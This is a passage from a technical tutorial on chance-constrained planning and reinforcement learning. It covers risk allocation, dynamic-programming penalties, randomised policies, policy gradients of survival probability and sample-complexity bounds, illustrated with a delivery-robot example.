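Equal division gives each delivery an allowance of 0.0005, a quarter of the shortcut's risk. A *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, can then never use the shortcut, and the whole limit goes unused. The joint limit permits five shortcuts, because

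$$1-(1-0.002)^5 = 0.00996,$$

while a sixth would raise the accident probability to 0.0119.

A *randomised* policy can do better under equal division. It can take the shortcut with probability 1/4 on every delivery, which makes the hazard exactly 0.0005 and yields about five shortcuts a day, but chance decides which deliveries get them. Suppose the shortcut saves 30 minutes on five of the deliveries and 2 minutes on the other fifteen. Taking it on the five where it saves the most time saves about 150 minutes a day, while choosing at random saves about 45.

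A destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so it also matters when the robot takes its shortcuts. Taking five at the start of the day loses 0.18 deliveries on average, compared with 0.03 at the end, although the accident probability is the same. If all shortcuts save the same time, the robot should take them at the end of the day.

### Moving risk to where it gains most

Choosing the right five deliveries is a small case of risk allocation. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed an iterative method in 2008 that starts from equal shares and corrects them:

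1. Divide the limit equally and compute the best plan under those shares.
2. At each step, compare the share with the risk that the plan really takes. Where the plan runs right along its safety margin, it uses the whole share. Elsewhere it leaves most of the share unused.
3. Take back part of the unused risk and divide it among the steps where the plan runs along its margin.
4. Compute a new plan, and repeat until the plan stops improving.

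No round of reallocation can make the plan worse, because the old plan still satisfies the new shares of the limit. Suppose a drone's position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A limit of 0.01 divided equally over 1,000 steps requires a margin of 43 cm. If the drone passes close to a wall on only ten of those steps, the method can move nearly the whole limit to those ten. Each then gets about 0.001, and the margin falls to 31 cm.

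Allocation becomes harder if the planner also chooses how strongly the controller corrects errors. The margin is the product of the spread of the position error, which depends on the feedback, and a number of standard deviations, which depends on the share. Optimising both factors at once is a nonconvex problem. The common approach alternates between improving the shares with the feedback fixed and improving the feedback with the shares fixed, but Barbosa and Löfberg point out that this need not converge even to a local optimum. They instead compute a set of feedback laws in advance and let the solver pick one while it chooses the shares.

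Each share of the risk belongs to a particular step, regardless of what has happened by then. But if the robot learns only on departure whether the long road has a traffic jam, it should save its risk for deliveries with jams. Nobody knows beforehand which deliveries those will be, so the designer has to calculate risk for each state.

### The risk that remains

The accident probability from a state onwards obeys a simple recursion. Let $r(s)$ be the probability of an accident in state $s$ itself, and let $P$ describe where the agent goes if it survives. Then

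$$\text{risk}_t(s) = r(s) + \big(1-r(s)\big)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\;\text{risk}_{t+1}(s'),$$

and at the last step $\text{risk}_T(s)=r(s)$. Either the accident happens now, or the agent survives and faces the average remaining risk of the states it may reach. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, calls this quantity the *execution risk*.

A single backward pass, from the last step to the first, gives the remaining risk in every state at every step. With one shortcut left to take, the delivery robot's remaining risk is 0.002. With two left it is $0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.002 = 0.003996$, with three 0.005988, with four 0.007976 and with five 0.00996. The risk at the start is the value to compare with $\delta$.

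This evaluates a given policy, but finding the best one is harder because the limit applies to all decisions jointly. Dynamic programming, the standard method for unconstrained problems, also works backwards, picking the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. That works because the best action in one state does not depend on what the policy does in states it can no longer reach. An accident limit removes this independence, since the robot can take a shortcut in a morning jam only if the policy takes fewer risks on other days or in other traffic. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) attribute the limits of earlier algorithms to this dependence, because those algorithms either needed strong heuristics or could not handle more than a few million states.

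A Lagrange multiplier removes the coupling by assigning a penalty $\lambda$ to an accident. In the delivery example, a penalty of 5,000 minutes adds an expected $0.002 \times 5{,}000 = 10$ minutes to each shortcut. The robot can therefore decide each delivery separately, taking the shortcuts that save 30 minutes and skipping those that save 2. Any penalty between about 1,000 and 15,000 minutes selects the same five shortcuts. As with a cap on expected cost, the computer only has to search for a suitable penalty.

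### Two ways to charge for an accident

Two dynamic-programming methods use such a penalty but apply it differently. Ono, Pavone and colleagues published the first in 2015 and applied it to robotic space exploration. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues restate it in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) and compare it with their own method.

Ono and colleagues start from the union bound and replace the probability of any unsafe step with the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. A sum fits into dynamic programming directly, because each unsafe step can carry its own charge. With $\ell(s,a)$ as the operating cost of a step, the recursion is

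$$J_t(s) = \min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[s \text{ unsafe}] + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

For each $\lambda$, the computer runs this recursion from the last step to the first and adds up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. It adjusts $\lambda$ until the sum meets the limit.

A vehicle that spends five steps on forbidden ground incurs the penalty $\lambda$ five times. The method can therefore prefer the more dangerous of two policies. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies with equal operating costs over three steps. One has a 0.1 chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe. The other has a 0.2 chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so the method picks the policy with twice the accident probability, however large $\lambda$ is.

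Schmid and colleagues charge only for the first unsafe step. They add a *survival flag* $b_t$ to the state, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 for good when the agent enters an unsafe state:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} \text{ safe}].$$

The policy earns $\lambda$ at the end if the flag is still 1, which has the same effect as a single charge when the flag falls. The recursion becomes

$$J_T(s,b) = \ell_T(s) - \lambda b, \qquad J_t(s,b) = \min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{t+1}(s',b')\Big\}.$$

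Before searching for $\lambda$, the algorithm computes the safest possible policy and the cheapest one. If the safest policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. If the cheapest policy is already within the limit, the search is unnecessary. Otherwise the right price lies between zero and

$$\frac{\text{cost of the safest policy} - \text{cost of the cheapest policy}}{\delta - \text{accident probability of the safest policy}}.$$

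The algorithm tries the midpoint of the interval of possible accident penalties, calculates the exact accident probability of the resulting policy, and discards the half that cannot contain the right penalty. Each repetition halves the bound on how far the final policy's cost can exceed the lowest achievable cost.

The flag doubles the number of states but adds little computation. Once the flag has fallen, $\lambda$ no longer affects anything, so the computer needs to solve for those states only once. Schmid and colleagues found their method slightly faster than the older one.

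### How much the union bound costs in practice

Schmid and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed under Gaussian noise for 20 steps. At each step the vehicle incurs a penalty equal to its squared distance from the centre of the map, and parts of the map are forbidden. They also planned 100 steps of fishing from a stock that almost never recovers once it falls below 13 units. The policy had to catch as much as possible while keeping the stock above that level throughout with probability 0.75.

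| Task | Permitted probability of any violation | Charge for every unsafe step | Survival flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first map (cost) | 0.1 | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Vehicle, second map (cost) | 0.4 | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| Vehicle, second map (cost) | 0.9 | 4,113 | 1,522 |
| Fishing (catch) | 0.25 | 121.69 | 130.13 |

The flag lowers the vehicle's cost by 4% on the first map and by 29% and 63% on the second, and raises the fishery's catch by 7%. On the first map and in the fishery, both policies were in fact equally safe, so the difference comes only from how the methods account for violations. In the fishery, the original method, which uses a union bound, would have found no acceptable policy.

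For the limit of 0.9, Schmid and colleagues separated two sources of conservatism, overcounting in the check on accident probability and overcounting in the penalty for unsafe steps. Using the true accident probability in the check, while still penalizing every unsafe step, lowered the cost from 4,113 to 3,330. Applying the penalty only once produced a larger reduction, to 1,522.

These gains are weak evidence about limits such as 0.01. Schmid and colleagues observe that the conservatism disappears as the safety probability approaches 1, if a perfectly safe policy exists. The vehicle can also leave the forbidden area, whereas a fatal accident is permanent. If the model has a permanent failure state and the designer penalizes only entering it, the two methods perform the same calculation.

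### Why the best policy may have to remember or flip a coin

A vehicle on permitted ground may or may not have crossed forbidden ground earlier. If it has, the penalty already applies, so the most efficient route is best. If it hasn't, it should keep its distance from forbidden ground. The best policy therefore depends on both the vehicle's position and a flag that records whether it has crossed. The flag is unnecessary when failure is a permanent state.

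Randomness can be necessary even then. Suppose every shortcut saves the delivery robot 10 minutes. At any price below 5,000 minutes per accident, the robot takes all 20 shortcuts, with an accident probability of 0.039. At any higher price it takes none. The search therefore ends with one policy that is too dangerous and one that uses no risk. Schmid and colleagues draw between two such policies at the start of the run, choosing the riskier one with probability

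$$p = \frac{\delta-\rho_{\text{low}}}{\rho_{\text{high}}-\rho_{\text{low}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{low}}$ and $\rho_{\text{high}}$ are their accident probabilities. Here $p$ is 0.255. On about one day in four the robot takes every shortcut, and on the other days none. This saves 50 minutes a day on average, slightly more than the 49.8 minutes from five fixed shortcuts, because it uses the last 0.00004 of the limit.

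The lowest cost for a given risk can always be reached with one deterministic policy or a random choice between two. On a graph of risk against cost, each deterministic policy is a point, and a random choice between two policies gives a point on the line between them. The lowest cost for a given risk lies on the edge of the region that these lines fill, and every point on that edge is either a single policy or a mixture of two.

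Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for individual decisions. Under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state by flipping a coin whose bias may depend on the state. If the limit is zero, the coin is unnecessary, because every action the policy might take must be perfectly safe, and it can always take the best of them.

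In their example, an agent has to travel from one corner of a map to the opposite corner past several dangerous regions. With a violation probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy they found goes around the dangerous regions and earns a mean reward of 0.8667. A randomized policy with the same violation probability earns 1.8259 by sometimes cutting through the middle and otherwise taking a more cautious route around than the deterministic policy does. This advantage lasts until the limit reaches about 22%, where a deterministic policy can cut through the middle every time. Randomizing helps when a slightly higher limit wouldn't improve the best deterministic policy but a much higher one would allow a new route.

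Shen and colleagues require that, from every safe state, the agent remain safe for the next $T$ steps with a given probability. This requirement starts afresh at each step instead of covering the whole run, so the total accident probability can rise far above the $T$-step limit over a long period of operation.

#### Arguments against the coin

A randomised policy meets the limit only on average over the random draw. On a day when the delivery robot draws the risky policy, its accident probability is 3.9%, almost four times the limit, and anyone who has seen the result of the draw knows this before the robot leaves. An owner who would refuse to send the robot out at that risk needs the limit to hold for each day's policy after the draw, and therefore needs a deterministic policy.

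Ayton and Williams also give practical reasons for using deterministic policies. Such policies are easier to interpret and repeat, and others have argued that randomised policies are difficult to execute reliably, especially when several agents have to coordinate.

But the best deterministic policy can be much harder to find than the best randomised one. Suppose one of 1,000 customers calls at random, and the policy must specify in advance which of them the robot would reach by shortcut. Each shortcut saves a different amount of time and adds a different amount to the accident probability. Choosing the set that saves the most time within the limit is the *knapsack problem*, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The problem is easy if the policy can be randomised, because the designer can rank the shortcuts by time saved per unit of risk, accept them in that order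 and flip a coin for the first one that no longer fits. Khonji notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for two steps, whereas efficient algorithms exist for randomised policies.

Khonji's algorithm finds a deterministic policy whose expected reward is within any chosen percentage of the best. It rounds rewards to a grid. For each state and rounded reward, it stores the lowest remaining risk at which a policy can earn at least that much. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy. The guarantee holds if rewards are never negative and each state shares possible futures with only a few others.

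Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, can handle larger problems but may miss the best policy. It replaces the limit on the whole policy with a stricter condition that it can check on one sequence of states and actions at a time. If every safe sequence the policy can produce meets this condition, the whole policy meets the limit. Vulcan can therefore explore promising sequences by random sampling without generating every state. It found a policy for a problem with about 35 trillion states in three minutes. On problems small enough to solve exactly, its policies earned a few percent less reward than the best policy, on average.

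### Failing on purpose

All these methods minimize average cost, and an accident can lower it. The policies in the fishing task cause collapses for this reason. The policy penalized for every unsafe step protects the stock until near the end and then fishes it to collapse, because a late collapse incurs few penalties. The policy with the survival flag receives the same penalty no matter when the stock collapses, so it catches what is left whenever the stock is already in serious danger.

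Schmid and colleagues (2026) give a three-state example with two actions, A and B. A has no cost and always fails, while B has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. Selecting each action with probability one half meets the required success rate of 25% at the lowest expected cost. Every successful run still has a cost of 1, so the whole saving comes from runs in which the policy selects A and is certain to fail.

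The example also has no optimal deterministic policy, since always choosing B has twice the cost of flipping the coin. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* describes an algorithm and claims that it converges to an optimal deterministic policy. Any such result needs conditions that exclude problems like this one.

Schmid and colleagues then tested the effect on a simulated robot that must reach a target within 15 steps while moving as little as possible. A run fails if the robot hits an obstacle or does not arrive in time, and the designer requires success in 60% of runs. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs in four environments, with the standard formulation first and their alternative second.

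| Environment | Failed runs | Successful runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 / 6.85 | 16.38 / 16.23 | 9.84 / 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.68 / 6.75 | 16.23 / 14.31 | 9.46 / 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 / 6.83 | 13.30 / 12.63 | 8.47 / 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 / 4.10 | 9.21 / 7.04 | 5.85 / 5.93 |

The robot can cover 3 units in one step, so it hardly moved in any failed run with a total cost below 1. Under the standard formulation, the policy meets the 60% requirement by sending the robot toward the target in about 60% of runs and keeping it near the start in the others. Under the alternative, the total cost of failed runs is several times as large because the robot tried to reach the target and something went wrong on the way.

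Giving up also raises the cost of the successful runs. The runs in which the policy stays at the start use up its permitted failures, so it has to take a long, safe route in the rest. In a separate delivery task, successful runs had an average cost of 21.8 under the standard formulation and 19.7 under the alternative, which uses the permitted failures on a shorter, riskier route. When Schmid and colleagues relaxed the required success rate under the standard formulation, the robot stayed at the start more often and the cost of successful runs did not fall.

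A robot that stays at the start harms nobody, but the calculation that keeps it there would also make it drive into a wall if that ended the run with the smallest penalty.

### Counting only the runs that succeed

To leave failed runs out of the cost, Schmid and colleagues give each run a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \text{cost}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{safe}]\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

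A failed run adds nothing to the second expectation, so its best weight is 0 and its cost is not counted. The policy can therefore no longer lower its overall cost through low-cost failures.

The weight is also 0 for successful runs whose cost exceeds a certain threshold. If every successful run counted in full, the policy would have an incentive to crash deliberately partway through a high-cost run, because crashing would remove the whole run from the calculation. A weight of 0 removes this incentive because the run is excluded whether or not it crashes.

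Applying the threshold requires the cost accumulated so far in the run, so the state must include it. In the experiments, this increased the number of states from 2,500 grid positions to 562,500, and computation took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of $\lambda$.

The grid also introduces an error, because the policy treats all positions within a cell as the same. Schmid and colleagues prove that the loss of safety is at most proportional to the horizon times the width of a cell. To guarantee the same limit over twice as many steps, the designer therefore needs cells half as wide, which means four times as many cells in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. The designer must also subtract this error from $\delta$ before computing the policy, so for a limit of 0.01 the error has to be smaller than 0.01.

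The new objective can leave several policies tied. In the three-state example, always choosing B and giving half of the successes a weight of 1 yields a weighted cost of 0.25. Flipping the coin and counting every success also yields 0.25, although the first policy succeeds twice as often. Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies. As written, however, this step counts only weighted successes, which are 25% for both policies, so it would not break the tie. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in their longer tasks.

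The alternative also has a higher cost when failed runs are included, for example 12.53 instead of 9.84 in the Simple environment. This matters only where the savings from a failed run still have value, as they do for the manager of an overheated office. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues conclude that the standard formulation suits tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint becomes meaningless after the first violation. A task with a risk of fatal accidents meets the second condition, but it meets the first only if someone replaces the robot after each accident.

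### When staying alive is worth more than failing

The incentive to fail depends on what the agent expects from the rest of the run. Suppose a crash ends the run and all further costs and rewards with it. A policy that pays $\lambda$ for an accident gains from crashing on purpose roughly when

$$\text{expected remaining cost} - \text{expected remaining reward} > \lambda .$$

If the agent's rewards exceed its costs, the left side is negative and the agent never benefits from crashing deliberately. If the objective contains only costs, as in most of the control problems above, the left side is positive throughout the run, and whether the agent benefits from crashing depends on $\lambda$.

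Suppose the delivery robot's designer minimises battery use. The long road takes 4 units of charge and the shortcut takes 1, so each shortcut saves 3 units for a risk of 0.002, or about 1,500 units per unit of accident probability. Crashing on purpose at the start of the day saves at most 80 units per unit of accident probability, the charge that 20 long trips would have used. The best policy therefore uses the allowed risk on shortcuts and does not crash on purpose.

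Now suppose only three of the 20 customers have a shortcut. The three shortcuts use 0.00599 of the limit, and the remaining 0.00401 has no useful purpose. The policy with the lowest average battery use uses the remainder to destroy the robot at the start of the day on about one day in 250. Each crash saves the 71 units that the day's deliveries would have used, which lowers average battery use by about 0.3 units per day. If each delivery also earns a reward worth 10 units, the same crash loses a profit of 129 units, so the policy leaves the rest of the limit unused.

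A generous limit therefore makes deliberate failure more likely, because the policy runs out of better uses for the risk and $\lambda$ falls. The experiments by Schmid and colleagues permitted failure in 40% of runs, which helps explain why the effect was so large. Under a limit of 0.01, deliberate failure can occur in at most one run in a hundred, but it could still account for every accident the limit allows, when the limit was meant to allow only for bad luck.

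A designer who minimises costs can often remove the incentive to fail more easily than by reweighting runs. The designer can add a one-time penalty for an accident, such as the price of a new robot plus the cost of the missed deliveries, and set it well above the largest cost that could remain. Failing then no longer lowers the total cost, and $\delta$ still limits how often accidents may happen. The penalty should apply only at the first unsafe step, because a penalty repeated at every later step would add up to less for late accidents.

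## Learning a policy from experience under the limit

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still train directly on its accident probability, because it can observe which of its runs end in an accident. But a policy that meets a strict limit rarely causes accidents, so the agent has few examples to learn from. If it trains on a real machine, each accident also causes the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

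### The gradient of the survival probability

Suppose a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, determines the policy $\pi_\theta$. *Policy gradient* methods estimate how a small change in each number would affect the expected reward, then move the numbers in the direction that increases it. To use such a method under an accident limit, the agent must also estimate how these changes would affect the survival probability $S_T$.

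Let $G$ be 1 if the whole run $\tau$ is safe and 0 otherwise. The survival probability is the sum of the probabilities of all safe runs:

$$S_T(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau), \qquad p_\theta(\tau) = \Pr(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The derivative of $p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta$ times the derivative of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. This leaves

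$$\nabla S_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Each term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is a *score*, the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. After a safe run the agent makes all the actions it took more probable, and after a run with an accident it leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain train agents with this formula in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They believe their earlier work was the first to state it explicitly, and suggest that the lack of such a formula may explain why most researchers cap expected cost instead. Mestres and colleagues derive it as a special case of a general rule for differentiating expectations, citing a 1990 paper for the general rule.

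The formula is correct on average but very noisy when accidents are rare, because nearly every run is then safe and adds its random scores to the estimate. Scores average zero under the policy that generates them, so subtracting 1 from $G$ leaves the expected value unchanged:

$$\nabla S_T(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-G)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

To lower the accident probability, the agent learns only from runs that contain an accident, making the actions that preceded it less probable. If the model has a permanent failure state, this update is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of −1 on entering that state, so standard algorithms can train on the accident probability without modification.

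The delivery robot from the previous section shows how much the subtraction matters. It makes 20 deliveries a day, and a shortcut carries an accident risk of 0.002. If it takes the shortcut with probability $x = 0.25$ on each delivery, its daily accident probability is 0.00995, with a slope of 0.0396 with respect to $x$. To estimate this slope from experience with a standard error of 10%, the robot needs about 6.7 million days with the original formula. With the corrected formula it needs about 42,000 days, which is still 115 years and includes about 420 accidents.

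#### Learning the remaining risk

Chen and colleagues reduce the noise in another way. They split $G$ into the part of the run that has already happened and the part still to come, and replace the second part with its expected value:

$$\nabla S_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_{0:t}\;Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $G_{0:t}$ is 1 if the run has been safe up to step $t$, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of staying safe from the next step to the end. A second learned function, the *critic*, estimates $Q$. The agent can then learn from the safe part of a run that later ends in an accident. Chen and colleagues prove that the weights on the scores have lower variance in this version. Their proof leaves out the scores, so they offer only an intuition that the whole estimate also has lower variance.

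With an accurate critic, the delivery robot could estimate the slope to within 10% in about seven days, after subtracting the average of $Q$ over its actions, because each choice would be informative whether or not an accident followed. But the critic must first estimate the probability of an accident per shortcut, which is 0.002. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 100 accidents, or 50,000 shortcuts, which would take the robot 10,000 days. This is about a quarter of the 42,000 days above because the critic assumes that all shortcuts are equally dangerous. If one shortcut is more dangerous than the rest, the critic will underestimate its risk.

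### Raising the penalty while the limit is broken

The gradient shows the agent how to become safer, but not how to weigh safety against reward. Chen and colleagues use a *primal-dual* loop, which adjusts both the policy and a price $\lambda$ for accidents:

1. Carry out a run with the current policy, and record the rewards and whether an accident happened.
2. Move $\theta$ a small step along the estimated gradient of $V(\theta)+\lambda S_T(\theta)$.
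3. Carry out a run with the new policy, add $\eta(1-\delta)$ to $\lambda$ if it had an accident and subtract $\eta\delta$ if it did not, but never let $\lambda$ fall below zero.

In the navigation experiment, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.002. A collision therefore raises $\lambda$ by 0.0019 and a safe run lowers it by 0.0001, so one collision offsets 19 safe runs. $\lambda$ can settle only when about one run in 20 has a collision, which is the limit.

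A guarantee follows from adding up the changes to $\lambda$. Let $A_k$ be 1 if the run used for the $k$-th price update had an accident and 0 otherwise. Stopping $\lambda$ at zero can only make it larger than the plain sum of its changes, so after $K$ updates

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \;\le\; \delta + \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as training continues, so the accident probability, averaged over all the policies the loop produces, ends up at or below $\delta$. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing and the bound does not fall to $\delta$.

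This guarantee covers the average over the sequence of policies, not each policy separately. If every shortcut saves the delivery robot 10 minutes, the best policy switches from taking all 20 shortcuts to taking none when the penalty reaches 5,000 minutes per accident. The loop moves the penalty back and forth across this value. In about a quarter of the iterations the policy has an accident probability of 3.9%, and in the others the probability is zero. The average is 1%, as required, but a designer who stops the training and installs the latest policy may get the dangerous one. Installing a policy chosen at random from the whole sequence would meet the limit on average, but it has the same drawback as the coin in the previous section.

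The proof that $\lambda$ stays bounded also assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes. Chen and colleagues call the algorithm that does this the ideal version. Their experiments use a practical version that takes a single gradient step per value of $\lambda$, so even the guarantee for the average does not formally apply.

### What an equal division costs in reward

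Training on the probability itself is worthwhile only if it earns more than the simpler method of capping the expected share of unsafe steps at $\delta/(T+1)$, which already guarantees the joint limit. Let $\hat P$ be the best reward under that cap and $P^\star$ the best reward under the joint limit. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\hat P \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

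where $\hat\lambda$ is the reward that the designer would gain per unit of relaxation of the cap.

The lower bound holds because every policy within the cap also meets the joint limit. For the upper bound, the unsafe share is zero in safe runs and at most 1 in all others, so its average is at most the probability of any unsafe step. Every policy that meets the joint limit therefore satisfies a looser cap of $\delta$. The two caps differ by $\delta T/(T+1)$, and each unit of relaxation gains at most $\hat\lambda$. This bound on the gain requires a class of policies rich enough to represent any behaviour.

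How informative the bound is depends on how long the agent stays unsafe. Suppose that every unsafe excursion lasts $m$ steps, and that the agent gains a reward of $v$ per unit of probability of having one. The cap allows excursions in only $\delta/m$ of runs, so the true loss is $v\delta(1-1/m)$, while the bound is $v\delta T/m$. The two are equal if the agent is unsafe for the entire run, with $m = T+1$. If an excursion lasts a single step, nothing is lost, but for $T = 1{,}000$ the bound is 1,000 times the value of the whole allowance. For long horizons, $\hat\lambda\delta T/(T+1)$ may still depend on $T$ because $\hat\lambda$ may grow with the horizon, even though $T/(T+1)$ approaches 1.

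#### The navigation and landing experiments

In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent chooses its velocity on a square map with five obstacles and has 20 steps to approach a goal. Its reward is the negative squared distance to the goal. The agent was trained for 250,000 episodes with $\delta = 0.05$. With either gradient formula, the safety rate averaged over training approached the target of 95%, and the version with a critic did so faster and varied less between runs. The critic estimates the probability of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using a curve with only two learned parameters. The average Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ settled at about 10 with the critic and 20 without it. Two exact solutions of the same problem would normally have the same multiplier, so at least one version had probably not found the optimum.

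The comparison with expected cost used many policies, each trained with a fixed penalty, and 500 test episodes per data point. At the same share of safe episodes, policies trained on the probability generally earned a higher return than those trained on expected cost. They also did so in a second task with a single large obstacle, a horizon of 100 steps and a less flexible policy. The advantage is plausible, since an agent penalised for every unsafe step has a reason to shorten its unsafe excursions even when that does not prevent any. But at a safety rate of 95%, 500 episodes give a standard error of about one percentage point, and a real limit on fatal accidents may be much smaller than that.

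A simulated lunar lander was also trained to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Over ten training runs with 200 test episodes each, it stayed below this speed in 84.3% of episodes without a constraint, 89.3% with a penalty on each unsafe step, and 93.7% with a penalty on the probability of any unsafe step during the episode. Both penalties had a coefficient of 150, and both lowered the return. This is weaker evidence than the navigation results because equal coefficients don't make the penalties equally strong when one applies once per episode and the other at every unsafe step.

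### A table of violation probabilities

Every policy gradient method has to estimate the accident probability again whenever the policy changes. Lu and Yi avoid this by learning the transition probabilities once and using them to check every candidate policy. Their method applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions. The constraint limits the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget $d$:

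$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\right) \le \delta .$$

For each policy, the computer fills in a table $q(s,b,t)$, whose entries are the probabilities of exceeding the budget from state $s$ at step $t$ with an amount $b$ of the budget left. It works backwards from a final step, where $q$ is 1 if the budget is already exhausted and 0 otherwise:

$$q(s,b,t) = \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(s',b',t+1).$$

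Here $a$ is the policy's action and $b'$ is the budget left after subtracting the action's cost. This is the recursion for remaining risk from the previous section, with the remaining budget in place of the survival flag. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi cut off the distant future, round every cost up and round the initial budget down, all of which err on the side of safety.

The agent learns $P$ from a simulator that can start from any state. It draws $n$ next states for each state-action pair and builds a confidence set of transition probabilities consistent with the sample. To compute each table entry, it uses the member of this set that makes a violation most probable. If the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the table overestimates the risk of every policy at once, including policies the designer thinks of only after seeing the data. The designer therefore doesn't have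 to test each policy separately, and the proof doesn't need a union bound over all possible policies.

#### The price of a safety margin

The number of samples that the method needs grows, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

$$\frac{M}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{M}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs of state and action. The first term is the usual cost of learning which policy earns the most. The second is the cost of proving that the chosen policy is safe. The *safety margin* $\rho$ enters through the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. With high probability, the algorithm returns a policy that fully respects the limit $\delta$, and whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with a violation probability of at most $\delta-\rho$, apart from any error in the planning step. A designer who wants to use nearly the whole limit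 has to choose a small $\rho$, and halving it quadruples the second term.

Since $\rho$ cannot exceed $\delta$, a strict limit forces a small margin. With $\rho = \delta/2$, the factor $1/\rho^2$ is 40,000 for a limit of 0.01 and 40 billion for a limit of $10^{-5}$. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case. But the worst case is taken over tasks with different limits, and the hardest ones need not have a small $\delta$. Estimating the accident probability of one fixed policy near $\delta$ to within about $\rho$ takes roughly $\delta/\rho^2$ runs, which is 400,000 instead of 40 billion in the second example. The lower bound therefore does not show that every task with a strict limit needs experience in proportion to $1/\rho^2$.

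The guarantee also requires that each action lead to only a limited number of next states, and that a planner be able to find the best certified policy, which may take exponentially long. Discounting also makes late accidents count for little, as it does in a cap on the unsafe share. If a fall has a one-time cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any fall after step 458 stays within a budget of 0.01. To cover 1,000 steps, the designer has to set the budget below about 0.00004.

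For tasks where the agent cannot build such a model, Lu and Yi propose a policy gradient method that trains against a tightened limit of $\delta-2\rho$, then tests the resulting policy on runs not used in training. It accepts the policy only if the measured violation rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\delta$, and otherwise returns no policy. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.0025$ and 95% confidence, the test takes about 1.2 million runs. Training has a weaker guarantee because it leads only to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help much, and that policy may fail the test.

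#### The power-grid experiment

Lu and Yi tested the table method on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and one battery. The agent can charge the battery, discharge it or leave it idle, and the probability of overloading the lines too much must not exceed 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 samples, it found the best possible policy in all 60, with a return of 4.46376.

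The comparison method caps the expected cost at $\delta d = 0.045$, which guarantees the same limit by Markov's inequality. It returned nothing with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million samples its return was 4.45489, and even perfect knowledge of the grid would raise it only to 4.45525. The gap to the best policy is 0.2%, so the probability constraint hardly improved the return in this task, though it greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

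### Keeping every update within the limit

A primal-dual loop corrects violations after they happen. Mestres and colleagues instead check each update before making it. Let $c(\theta)$ be the accident probability minus $\delta$, so that a negative value means that the policy is within the limit. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a change in direction $u$, and their method replaces it with the closest direction $\xi$ that satisfies

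$$\alpha\,c(\theta)+\nabla c(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

If $u$ already satisfies this condition, the agent uses it unchanged. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much of the remaining room below the limit one update may use, and $\beta$ penalises large changes, whose effect on the risk is harder to predict from the gradient. With exact values and a step size $h$, each update gives

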